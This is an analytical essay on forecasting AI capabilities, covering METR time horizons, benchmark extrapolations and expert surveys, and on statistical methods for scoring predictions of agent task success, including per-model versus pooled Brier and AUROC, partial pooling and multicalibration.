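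The forecasts are much further apart. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals. (The longer horizon comes from the AI Futures Project, which uses it as a possible threshold for AI that automates coding.)

| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
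| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The equal Brier scores are unsurprising because the fit gives each model its own ability, which can lie above or below the growth curve. Once a model has attempted many tasks, those results determine its estimated ability, and the curve barely affects the forecasts for its other tasks. The scores therefore measure how well the fit predicts task results for models that METR has already measured. The cross-validation by Nguyen and Fithian has the same limit. It can be used to choose between ways of converting human time into difficulty, but not between growth curves. A proper test of the curves would fit each one to models released before some date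 and forecast the results of later models from their release dates alone. Few leading models come out each year, so this test would take a long time to show which curve forecasts best.

Each interval in the table also assumes that its curve is right. An analyst who considers the linear and quadratic curves equally likely should combine them. For the 125-year horizon, the combined distribution has a standard deviation of about 18 months, compared with about 7 for the linear curve and 11 for the quadratic. Nearly three-quarters of the combined variance comes from not knowing which curve applies. Moss adds that even the separate intervals are too narrow, because the fit treats the human times as exact.

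Older data did not narrow the choice. Thomas Kwa of METR commented that curves other than the linear one and a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit badly if the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019, but when Moss added METR's older results, the four scores moved even closer together. Moss's power law pointed to accelerating growth, whereas *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the point of fastest growth had already passed. The paper appeared in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for that model was twice the previous leader's, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown, although a single noisy estimate can't rule one out.

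### Benchmark scores a year ahead

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extrapolated trends to make forecasts for around the turn of 2026, about the same date as the survey respondents' forecasts. They fitted a straight line relating release date to a model's Elo rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and an S-shaped curve relating Elo to benchmark score. They made one forecast for a simple agent and, where they had the data, another for the best agents anyone had reported.

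| Benchmark | Extrapolation, simple agent | Extrapolation, best agent | Survey median | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The results are the best reported scores, so they fairly test only the best-agent forecasts. The RE-Bench extrapolation used agents that METR had not tuned much, which may explain part of its large error. On the other two benchmarks, the extrapolation and the survey were wrong in the same direction by similar amounts, so their agreement was poor evidence that either was right.

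Before making these forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 older models, repeatedly fitting to earlier releases and predicting later ones. For the leading models, the root-mean-square error was 12.5 percentage points when they predicted scores directly from release dates and 9.5 points when they predicted Elo ratings first and then scores from those ratings. Replacing Elo with another measure of general ability, calculated from the other benchmarks, lowered the error to 8.2 points, but they chose Elo because nearly all leading models had a rating. Some test periods were as short as two months, and they warn that the backtest gives little evidence about longer forecasts. It also tested only the central forecasts, not the intervals.

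Their intervals came from bootstrapping, which refits the curves to random resamples of the data. This captures the uncertainty from having few models but assumes that the curves have the right shape and that progress continues in the same way. For RE-Bench, they expected the best score to reach the human expert level around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level by the end of 2025, though its evaluation covered only five of the seven tasks. The interval contained the actual date, but it spanned nearly eight years, which is too wide to help much with planning.

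Metaculus has a longer record than either group. In 2023, it analysed its resolved questions about AI, which covered company strategy, funding and legislation as well as capabilities. On 64 yes/no questions, its users' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. On 88 questions about a number or date, with each question's range rescaled from 0 to 1, the CRPS was 0.096. A forecast that spread probability evenly over the range would have scored 0.172.

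Both scores are better than the baselines, but the baselines are weak. Forecasting 50% for every yes/no question scores 0.25, and Metaculus did not report the score for forecasting the base rate. The even spread is easy to beat if the question allowed too wide a range. Metaculus also simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same probabilities, who scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation treated the 64 questions as independent, so it probably understates the role of luck.

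Metaculus publishes a second forecast that weights users by their past accuracy and pushes the result towards the extremes. It scored better than the first on yes/no questions (0.182) but worse on numbers and dates (0.103). One analyst explained that users had already been overconfident on the numerical questions with the worst scores, so pushing those forecasts further towards the extremes made them worse.

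### Expert panels

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in November and December 2025 badly underestimated how well models would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

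Half of all results should be above the median forecast, so one such result is not in itself a sign of poor calibration. Reaching the 2030 forecast within weeks is stronger evidence, but the benchmark is small. A reader pointed out that it had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while each of the four previous leaders had solved one. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Because the forecast is for the best score by any model, each further attempt is another chance for a lucky result to raise it. Forecasts of what a typical leading model will score will therefore tend to be too low.

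In September 2025, the institute had also reported that both subject experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on the older tests MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading). Expertise seems to do little to prevent such underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants made their forecasts in 2022, and the questions resolved by mid-2025.

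The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% horizon, made in April and May 2026, are harder to judge. The median dates for an 80% horizon of eight hours ranged from 2028 for superforecasters to 2037 for the public. If the horizon doubled every 4.3 months from METR's 70-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, as in Moss's linear fit, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, before the earliest of these medians. The starting estimate is uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, but that would bring the date forward by only about a month.

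Models may pass this threshold before METR can measure it well. On the curves fitted to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is 5 to 10 times the 80% horizon. At that ratio, an 80% horizon of eight hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of roughly 40 to 80 hours, and METR considers its estimates unreliable beyond 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' AI research capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

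The median expert's forecast also understates the panel's uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. Averaging all the experts' distributions would therefore give a distribution with a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a typical expert. Given the recent misses, the wider distribution seems safer, though too few questions have resolved to test it.

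### Predict a new model's horizon from other benchmarks

Forecasters can predict a model's results better once its developer has published some of its scores. In February 2026, one forecaster predicted the 50% time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before METR released its estimates. The forecaster combined results from ten benchmarks into a single ability score, then related that score to METR's time horizons for eight earlier models.

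The first fit put Opus 4.6 far ahead, mainly because of one very high score on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster suspected that both developers had published their most flattering results, and used judgment to lower the predictions to about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex. Google then published a long list of scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which changed the estimated difficulty of two benchmarks. The revised fit put Codex slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model had any new results. Forecasts should have wide intervals when the ranking depends this much on a third model's scores.

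METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the estimate is so uncertain that it hardly tests the prediction. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Predictions of 6, 9 and 30 hours would all have been inside the interval. A forecaster predicting METR's published number should therefore use a wider distribution than one predicting the model's true horizon, because the published number also contains measurement error.

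### Ask language models to estimate another agent's success rate

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested whether language models can make such predictions. In the Delphi method, experts give independent estimates, see an anonymous summary of the group's views and can then revise. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with copies of a language model, each playing a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. To test accuracy, they used five copies and a single round without revision.

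Researchers took published success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one agent's result at a time and asked a panel of language models to estimate it from the other agents' results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points. The correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and expected calibration error (ECE) was only 1.6 to 4.1 points.

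Most of this skill came from knowing which agents were involved. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing near the average of the other agents produces a negative correlation, because leaving out a strong agent lowers that average. Revealing the agents' names restored most of the accuracy, while a description of the benchmark alone barely helped. For a model that does not exist yet, a panel would have no reputation or earlier scores to use.

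Most of the hidden agents also scored between weaker and stronger agents that the panel could see. The largest deviation on CyberGym came when the hidden agent was better than every agent shown, which is also the case when forecasting the next leading model. The study therefore supports using language models to fill gaps in a table of existing results, but it is much weaker evidence that they can forecast future ones.

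The panels' intervals were also less reliable than their central estimates. The ranges the copies considered plausible contained the true rate in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Discussion can make the spread of estimates more misleading. In a separate exercise on ransomware risk, copies of the same model playing different specialists differed by 2.4 points at first but by only 0.5 points after seeing the group's views. The difference between panels run on different models barely changed, falling from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the differences between models.

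## Report accuracy for the whole group and for each model

Lorenz and Fritz report errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, averaged over many agents. Most published accuracy figures are similar averages. They can hide errors that cancel between models, and a forecaster can score well on them just by knowing which models are strong. Someone who relies on one model needs figures for that model, but these are based on fewer results and are much noisier.

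### Three forecasters and two models

Suppose models A and B attempt the same 100 tasks, half of them easy and half hard. Model A passes 80, including all 50 easy tasks and 30 hard ones. Model B passes 40, including 35 easy tasks and 5 hard ones. Three people forecast the results:

- The *base-rate forecaster* says 60% every time.
- The *model-only forecaster* says 80% for every attempt by A and 40% for every attempt by B.
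- The *model-and-task forecaster* says 100% and 60% for A's easy and hard tasks, and 70% and 10% for B's.

| Forecaster | Brier, A | Brier, B | Brier, pool | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model-only | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Model-and-task | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

All three forecasters are perfectly calibrated for the pool, but the base-rate forecaster is 20 points too low for A and 20 points too high for B. Pooling can hide calibration error this way but can't create it, because the pooled gap at each forecast value is an average of the models' gaps, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

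Errors cancel only if they have opposite signs. All the models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident, so pooling them would not have hidden the error. Errors are more likely to cancel when the same assessor or success curve is used for both strong and weak models.

The model-only forecaster has a pooled AUROC of 0.71, although it uses no information about the tasks. The results contain 9,600 pairs of a success and a failure. The forecaster correctly ranks the 4,800 pairs in which A succeeded and B failed, and misranks the 800 in which B succeeded and A failed. The remaining 4,000 pairs compare two results from the same model, so they are ties.

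### Resolution between models and within them

Resolution splits exactly into a part between models and a part within them:

$$\text{Resolution} = \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}(\bar{o}_j-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{between models}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\sum_k \frac{n_{jk}}{N_j}(o_{jk}-\bar{o}_j)^2}_{\text{within models}}$$

Model $j$ has $N_j$ of the $N$ results and a success rate of $\bar{o}_j$. The success rate across all models is $\bar{o}$. Model $j$ has $n_{jk}$ results with forecast $k$, and their success rate is $o_{jk}$.

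For the model-and-task forecaster, the between-model part of resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The within-model part is the average of 0.2² for A and 0.3² for B, or 0.065. Together they make 0.105, which is the difference between the uncertainty of 0.24 and the Brier score of 0.135. Only the within-model part helps someone who has already chosen a model and wants to know which tasks to give it.

The formula groups results by both model and forecast, so the between-model part of resolution depends only on the models' success rates and is the same for every forecaster. Ignoring the differences between models increases a forecaster's calibration error. With this grouping, the base-rate forecaster has a resolution of 0.04 and a calibration error of 0.04. The usual pooled decomposition groups by forecast alone, which reduces both to zero and hides the forecaster's failure to distinguish between models.

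### What raises a pooled AUROC

AUROC has its own split. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, write it as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{cross}}$$

where $w$ is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same unit. They use a model's repeated attempts at one task as the unit, but the formula also works with whole models. For the model-only forecaster, $w$ is 4,000/9,600, or 0.42, and 0.42 × 0.50 + 0.58 × 0.86 gives the pooled 0.71.

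If every model has the same number of results, $w$ is at most one divided by the number of models, which is less than 4% for the 26 models in METR's data. At least 96% of the pairs then compare different models, which mixes knowledge of the models with knowledge of the tasks.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* measured how far knowledge of the models alone can go, using results for 497 agents on 17 benchmarks. The agents' abilities came from an IRT fit, and only the task difficulties changed:

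| Difficulty assigned to each task | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same for every task | 0.715 |
| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 |
| Its own fitted difficulty | 0.937 |
| Another task's difficulty, at random | 0.610 |

A forecaster who can't tell any two tasks apart therefore scores 0.715, and one who knows only which benchmark a task belongs to scores 0.806. The 0.937 is a ceiling because that fit used the results. Predictions of difficulty from task features were much weaker than these figures might suggest. Within benchmarks, their rank correlation with fitted difficulty was 0.40 on familiar benchmarks and 0.23 on new ones, where 1 would be perfect.

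The source of the inflation depends on the collection. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also analysed 17 models on LiveClawBench, a set of 134 agent tasks in ten domains. Predictions based only on the model's identity had a pooled AUROC of 0.568, those based only on the task's domain and its designers' difficulty rating had 0.826, and those based on all three had 0.845. These 17 models probably differed less in ability than the 497 agents, which date from 2023 to 2026.

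*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can also reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose a fourth forecaster knows a little about the tasks and nothing about the models. This person gives 50 tasks a higher forecast and the other 50 a lower one. A passes 43 of the first 50 and 37 of the others, while B passes 25 and 15. The AUROC is about 0.60 within each model but 0.58 for the pool. By pooled AUROC, this forecaster would rank far below the model-only forecaster, who can't rank any model's tasks.

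The remedy is to calculate AUROC separately for each model, but this can cause two problems. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that AUROC is undefined for a model that passes every task or fails every task, since there are no pairs of a success and a failure to compare. The second problem arises when the forecast for each task is the model's success rate on all its other tasks. Model A passed 80 of 100 tasks, so its forecast is 79/99 for each task it passed and 80/99 for each task it failed. Every failure then gets a higher forecast than every success, and the AUROC within the model is zero. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes this effect for repeated attempts at one problem and recommends 0.5 as the neutral reference.

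### The same problem with task types and repeated attempts

A forecaster can also score well by recognizing easy types of task. *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) tested forecasts of whether an agent would answer a question correctly, either straight away or after searching the web. On 1,632 questions, using each action's past success rate as the forecast gave a Brier score of 0.2145. Language-model forecasts, corrected with 120 earlier questions, lowered the score to 0.1797. Using the past average for each of five question types gave 0.1836, which achieved 89% of that improvement.

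The overall score also did not show that the corrected forecasts were worse than the averages on comparison questions (0.058 against 0.039), which the agent nearly always answered correctly. The corrected forecasts were better on one type of two-step question (0.224 against 0.246).

These forecasts were also nearly useless for deciding when to search. A forecast can be well calibrated both with and without search and still fail to predict how much searching helps on a given question. Searching raised the success rate by 5.7 points on average, but the gain varied between questions with a standard deviation of 21.4 points. The predictors fitted to past results explained less than 2% of that variation.

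Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, distinguished recognizing easy tasks from predicting whether a particular attempt would succeed. The study trained a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step its chance of completing a task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Four versions of the training cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, so much of the improvement came from learning the base rate.

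Pooled AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But AUROC for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task showed no clear gain, going from 0.61 before training to between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. The agent had become better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. In a second game, TextWorld, ranking within tasks did improve, by 0.07 over the first three steps. The main results cover a single small model, so they compare ranking across tasks with ranking within tasks, not one model with another.

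A forecast made before an attempt has to give every attempt by the same model at the same task the same probability, so poor ranking within a task isn't a defect in such a forecast. Ranking within a task does matter when deciding whether to stop an attempt in progress. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping attempts early helped only if AUROC within tasks reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. Allocating computing time based on what was known about task difficulty worked better.

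### How much data each model needs

The table shows the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, for three measures, assuming one attempt per task and unrelated tasks. The Brier scores come from the model-and-task forecaster, and the AUROC row is for forecasts that contain no information.

| Measure | A, 20 tasks | A, 100 tasks | B, 20 tasks | B, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
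| Success rate | 9 points | 4 points | 11 points | 5 points |
| Brier score | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| AUROC | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Twenty tasks can reveal a 30-point bias but not a 10-point one, and they can't distinguish an AUROC of 0.7 from chance. One hundred tasks usually can. The precision of AUROC also depends on the balance of successes and failures. Its standard error is 0.13 for a model that passes 95 of 100 tasks, about the same as for one that passes 10 of 20.

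Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average success rate over $M$ tasks with $r$ attempts each, which can be written as

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{v}{r}\right)$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success probability between tasks and $v$ is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. Suppose a model has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, so that $\tau^2$ is 0.16 and $v$ is 0.09. With 20 tasks, the standard error is 11.2 points for one attempt each, 9.4 for six attempts, and never less than 8.9. With 100 tasks and one attempt each, it is 5.0. (If the forecaster cares only about those 20 tasks, further attempts can reduce the error towards zero.)

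Related tasks also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If 100 tasks come in 20 families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 33 unrelated tasks. The standard error near a 50% success rate then rises from 5 points to 8.7. An analyst can allow for this by resampling whole families:

1. Draw as many families as the data contain, at random and with replacement.
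2. Keep every task and every model's attempts in each drawn family, counting a family twice if it was drawn twice.
3. Recalculate all the scores, and repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values for each score.

Other links between tasks can also define the groups. Ning and colleagues group questions that rely on the same web page, which leaves 1,081 groups from 1,632 questions. Keeping all the models together in each draw also makes comparisons between them more precise, because an unusually hard family of tasks affects every model. These intervals cover only uncertainty about the tasks, so a claim about other models also requires resampling the models.

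Chance gaps between forecasts and outcomes also raise ECE in small samples, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If such a forecaster spreads forecasts evenly over ten bins, the expected ECE is about 0.23 with 20 tasks, 0.10 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000. With ten models and 100 tasks each, ECE would therefore average about 0.10 when calculated separately for each model and 0.03 when the forecasts are pooled, even though there was no miscalibration to cancel.

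*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found in simulations that this bias was largest for perfectly calibrated forecasts. Using bins with equal numbers of cases reduced it, as did corrected estimates that subtract the expected effect of chance. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found such corrections most helpful with many bins or few cases. The bias can also change decisions. When Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers, the choice matched their best estimate of the right one for only three classifiers. With a measure they designed, it matched for seven.

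With fewer than a few hundred tasks per model, average bias is usually a better guide to calibration than ECE. Average bias can miss errors that cancel out, but chance doesn't systematically raise or lower it.

### Choose weights that match the question

A pooled score depends on how much each model and task counts. Suppose model A had attempted 300 tasks and passed 240, while B's record stayed the same. The pooled success rate would be 70% instead of 60%. A constant forecast of 70% would be calibrated for the pool but 10 points too low for A and 30 points too high for B.

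To judge how well a forecaster does on a typical model, weight all models equally. A company that sends most of its work to model A should instead weight models by use. Nguyen and Fithian weight models equally and divide each task's weight among its attempts, so repeated attempts don't make a task count more. Weighting tasks equally then shows how good the forecasts are for a randomly chosen task, and weighting families equally shows how good they are for a randomly chosen family.

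Weighting groups equally can make a score depend on a few cases. SearchHorizonBench has five question types, each worth a fifth of the score. Four types have 400 questions each and the fifth has 32, so one question of the rare type counts as much as 12.5 questions of any other type.

Averaging AUROC within models also requires a choice of weights. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each unit by its number of success-failure pairs, which reduces noise but gives more influence to models with many results and success rates near 50%. An equal average counts every model the same, including those whose AUROC is mostly noise.

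### Partial pooling

A model with few results is hard to forecast from its own record, while the group's average may not suit it. Partial pooling combines the two. For a success rate, the estimate is

$$\hat{o}_j = \frac{n_j\,\bar{o}_j + m\,\mu}{n_j + m}, \qquad m = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{s^2} - 1$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tasks model $j$ has attempted, $\mu$ is the group's average success rate and $s$ is the standard deviation of true success rates between models. The number $m$ is how many tasks' worth of evidence the group average provides. (The formula for $m$ assumes that the models' rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.)

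Suppose the group average is 60% and a new model passes 18 of 20 tasks. If models' pass rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, as A's and B's do, $m$ is 5 and the estimate is 84%. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, $m$ is 95 and the estimate is 65%. As the model attempts more tasks, the estimate depends more on its own record.

The same idea applies to abilities and difficulties. The IRT fit in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* assumes that both are normally distributed around zero and estimates their spread. This pulls extreme estimates based on few results toward zero. Without it, an error in an agent's ability could push the difficulties of its tasks in the opposite direction. Sharing one slope between all success curves, which improved METR's forecasts, is the extreme case because it pools the slope completely, though it doesn't pool the level at all.

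An analyst can also use another model's results on individual tasks to estimate how a new model will do on them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues start with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure on each task, then add the other model's results at full or half weight. If the other model passed a task 8 times out of 10, half weight gives a starting estimate of 5/7, or 71%. Two failures by the new model would lower it to 5/9, or 56%.

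Partial pooling biases the estimates for unusual models. If a model's true success rate is 95% and it has attempted 20 tasks, the estimate is on average 88% with $m = 5$ and 66% with $m = 95$. The newest leading model is often unusual, so the method can understate a dangerous skill when it first appears. Replacing the group average with a prediction based on the model's other benchmark scores should reduce this bias. Reporting the model's raw success rate next to the adjusted one is also sensible.

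### Multicalibration

Partial pooling lowers the expected error but doesn't guarantee calibration for any model. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, up to a small tolerance. The groups can overlap, so the list might include each model, each benchmark and all tasks longer than an hour.

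The usual method looks for a group and a forecast value where the average forecast differs from the success rate by more than the tolerance. It shifts those forecasts by the gap and repeats the search until it finds no more such gaps. A correction of size $g$ to a share $q$ of the cases lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by $qg^2$, so the process has to end.

If every forecast starts at 60%, the method would raise A's forecasts to 80% and lower B's to 40%. Each shift lowers the pooled Brier score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, so together they lower it from 0.24 to 0.20. If the list also includes easy tasks and hard tasks, the method then corrects A's 80% forecasts, because A passes all the easy tasks and only 60% of the hard ones. After similar corrections for B, the method arrives at the model-and-task forecasts, which have a Brier score of 0.135.

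The choice of groups is therefore crucial. If the list contains only the two models, the model-only forecasts already pass, even though they can't rank any model's tasks. A new model isn't on the list, so its forecasts benefit only if broader groups, such as models from the same developer, represent it well.

Multicalibration also needs a lot of data. With 26 models and ten forecast bins, METR's 228 tasks would provide at most 23 tasks on average for each of the 260 combinations, so a measured success rate near 50% would typically be off by about 10 points. Correcting gaps of that size would mostly add noise. Reducing the typical error to 5 points would require about 100 tasks per combination, or 1,000 per model. Partial pooling is more practical with the amount of data now common for agent tasks, while multicalibration suits large sets of short questions.

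### A completed reporting table

Suppose a *task-only forecaster* gives 85% to every easy task and 35% to every hard one, whichever model attempts it. For A and B together, 85% of attempts at easy tasks and 35% of attempts at hard ones succeed, so these forecasts are perfectly calibrated for the pool. The pooled AUROC is 0.76, and the Brier score is 26% lower than that of the base-rate forecaster. The full report is less favourable:

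| Measure | Pool | Model A | Model B | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 100, shared | 100 | 100 | How far to trust the other lines |
| Weights | Models equal, tasks equal | Tasks equal | Tasks equal | Whether the averages match the intended use |
| Brier score | 0.178 | 0.163 | 0.193 | Which forecaster to use on the same cases |
| Skill over the model's own base rate | 11% | −2% | 20% | Whether to use the forecasts or just state the model's success rate |
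| Average bias | 0 points | −20 points | +20 points | Whether to raise or lower all forecasts for a model |
| Calibration slope | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Whether to pull forecasts together or spread them out |
| AUROC within the model | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Which tasks to give the model first |
| Worst-served model | A, by skill | – | – | Whether any model needs its own correction |

Skill is the percentage by which the forecasts improve on a constant forecast of each model's own success rate, similar to PredictaBoard's rescaled score. The pooled figure falls from 26% to 11% because this baseline already accounts for A being stronger than B. For A, the task-only forecasts are slightly worse than a constant forecast of 80%, although they rank its tasks well.

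The calibration slope here is the slope of a straight line fitted to the outcomes against the forecasts. It is below 1 if the forecasts are too spread out and above 1 if they are too close together. A's value of 0.8 and B's of 1.2 average to a pooled slope of 1, so this error cancels too. (A slope in log-odds, as in Platt scaling, would be infinite for A because it passed every easy task.)

A real report should add intervals based on task families, and readers should expect the forecasts for the worst-predicted model to look worse than they are. Among 26 models with 100 tasks each and success rates near 50%, the largest average bias would typically be about 11 points even if every forecast were perfectly calibrated.

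In this example, adding one number per model to the log-odds of its forecasts fixes most of the problem. If that number is chosen so that each model's average forecast matches its success rate, the forecasts become about 95% and 65% for A, and 65% and 15% for B. The pooled Brier score falls from 0.178 to 0.137, close to the model-and-task forecaster's 0.135. The shift would probably help even with only 20 tasks per model, because the typical error in each model's measured success rate would be 9 to 11 points, about half the bias that the shift removes.
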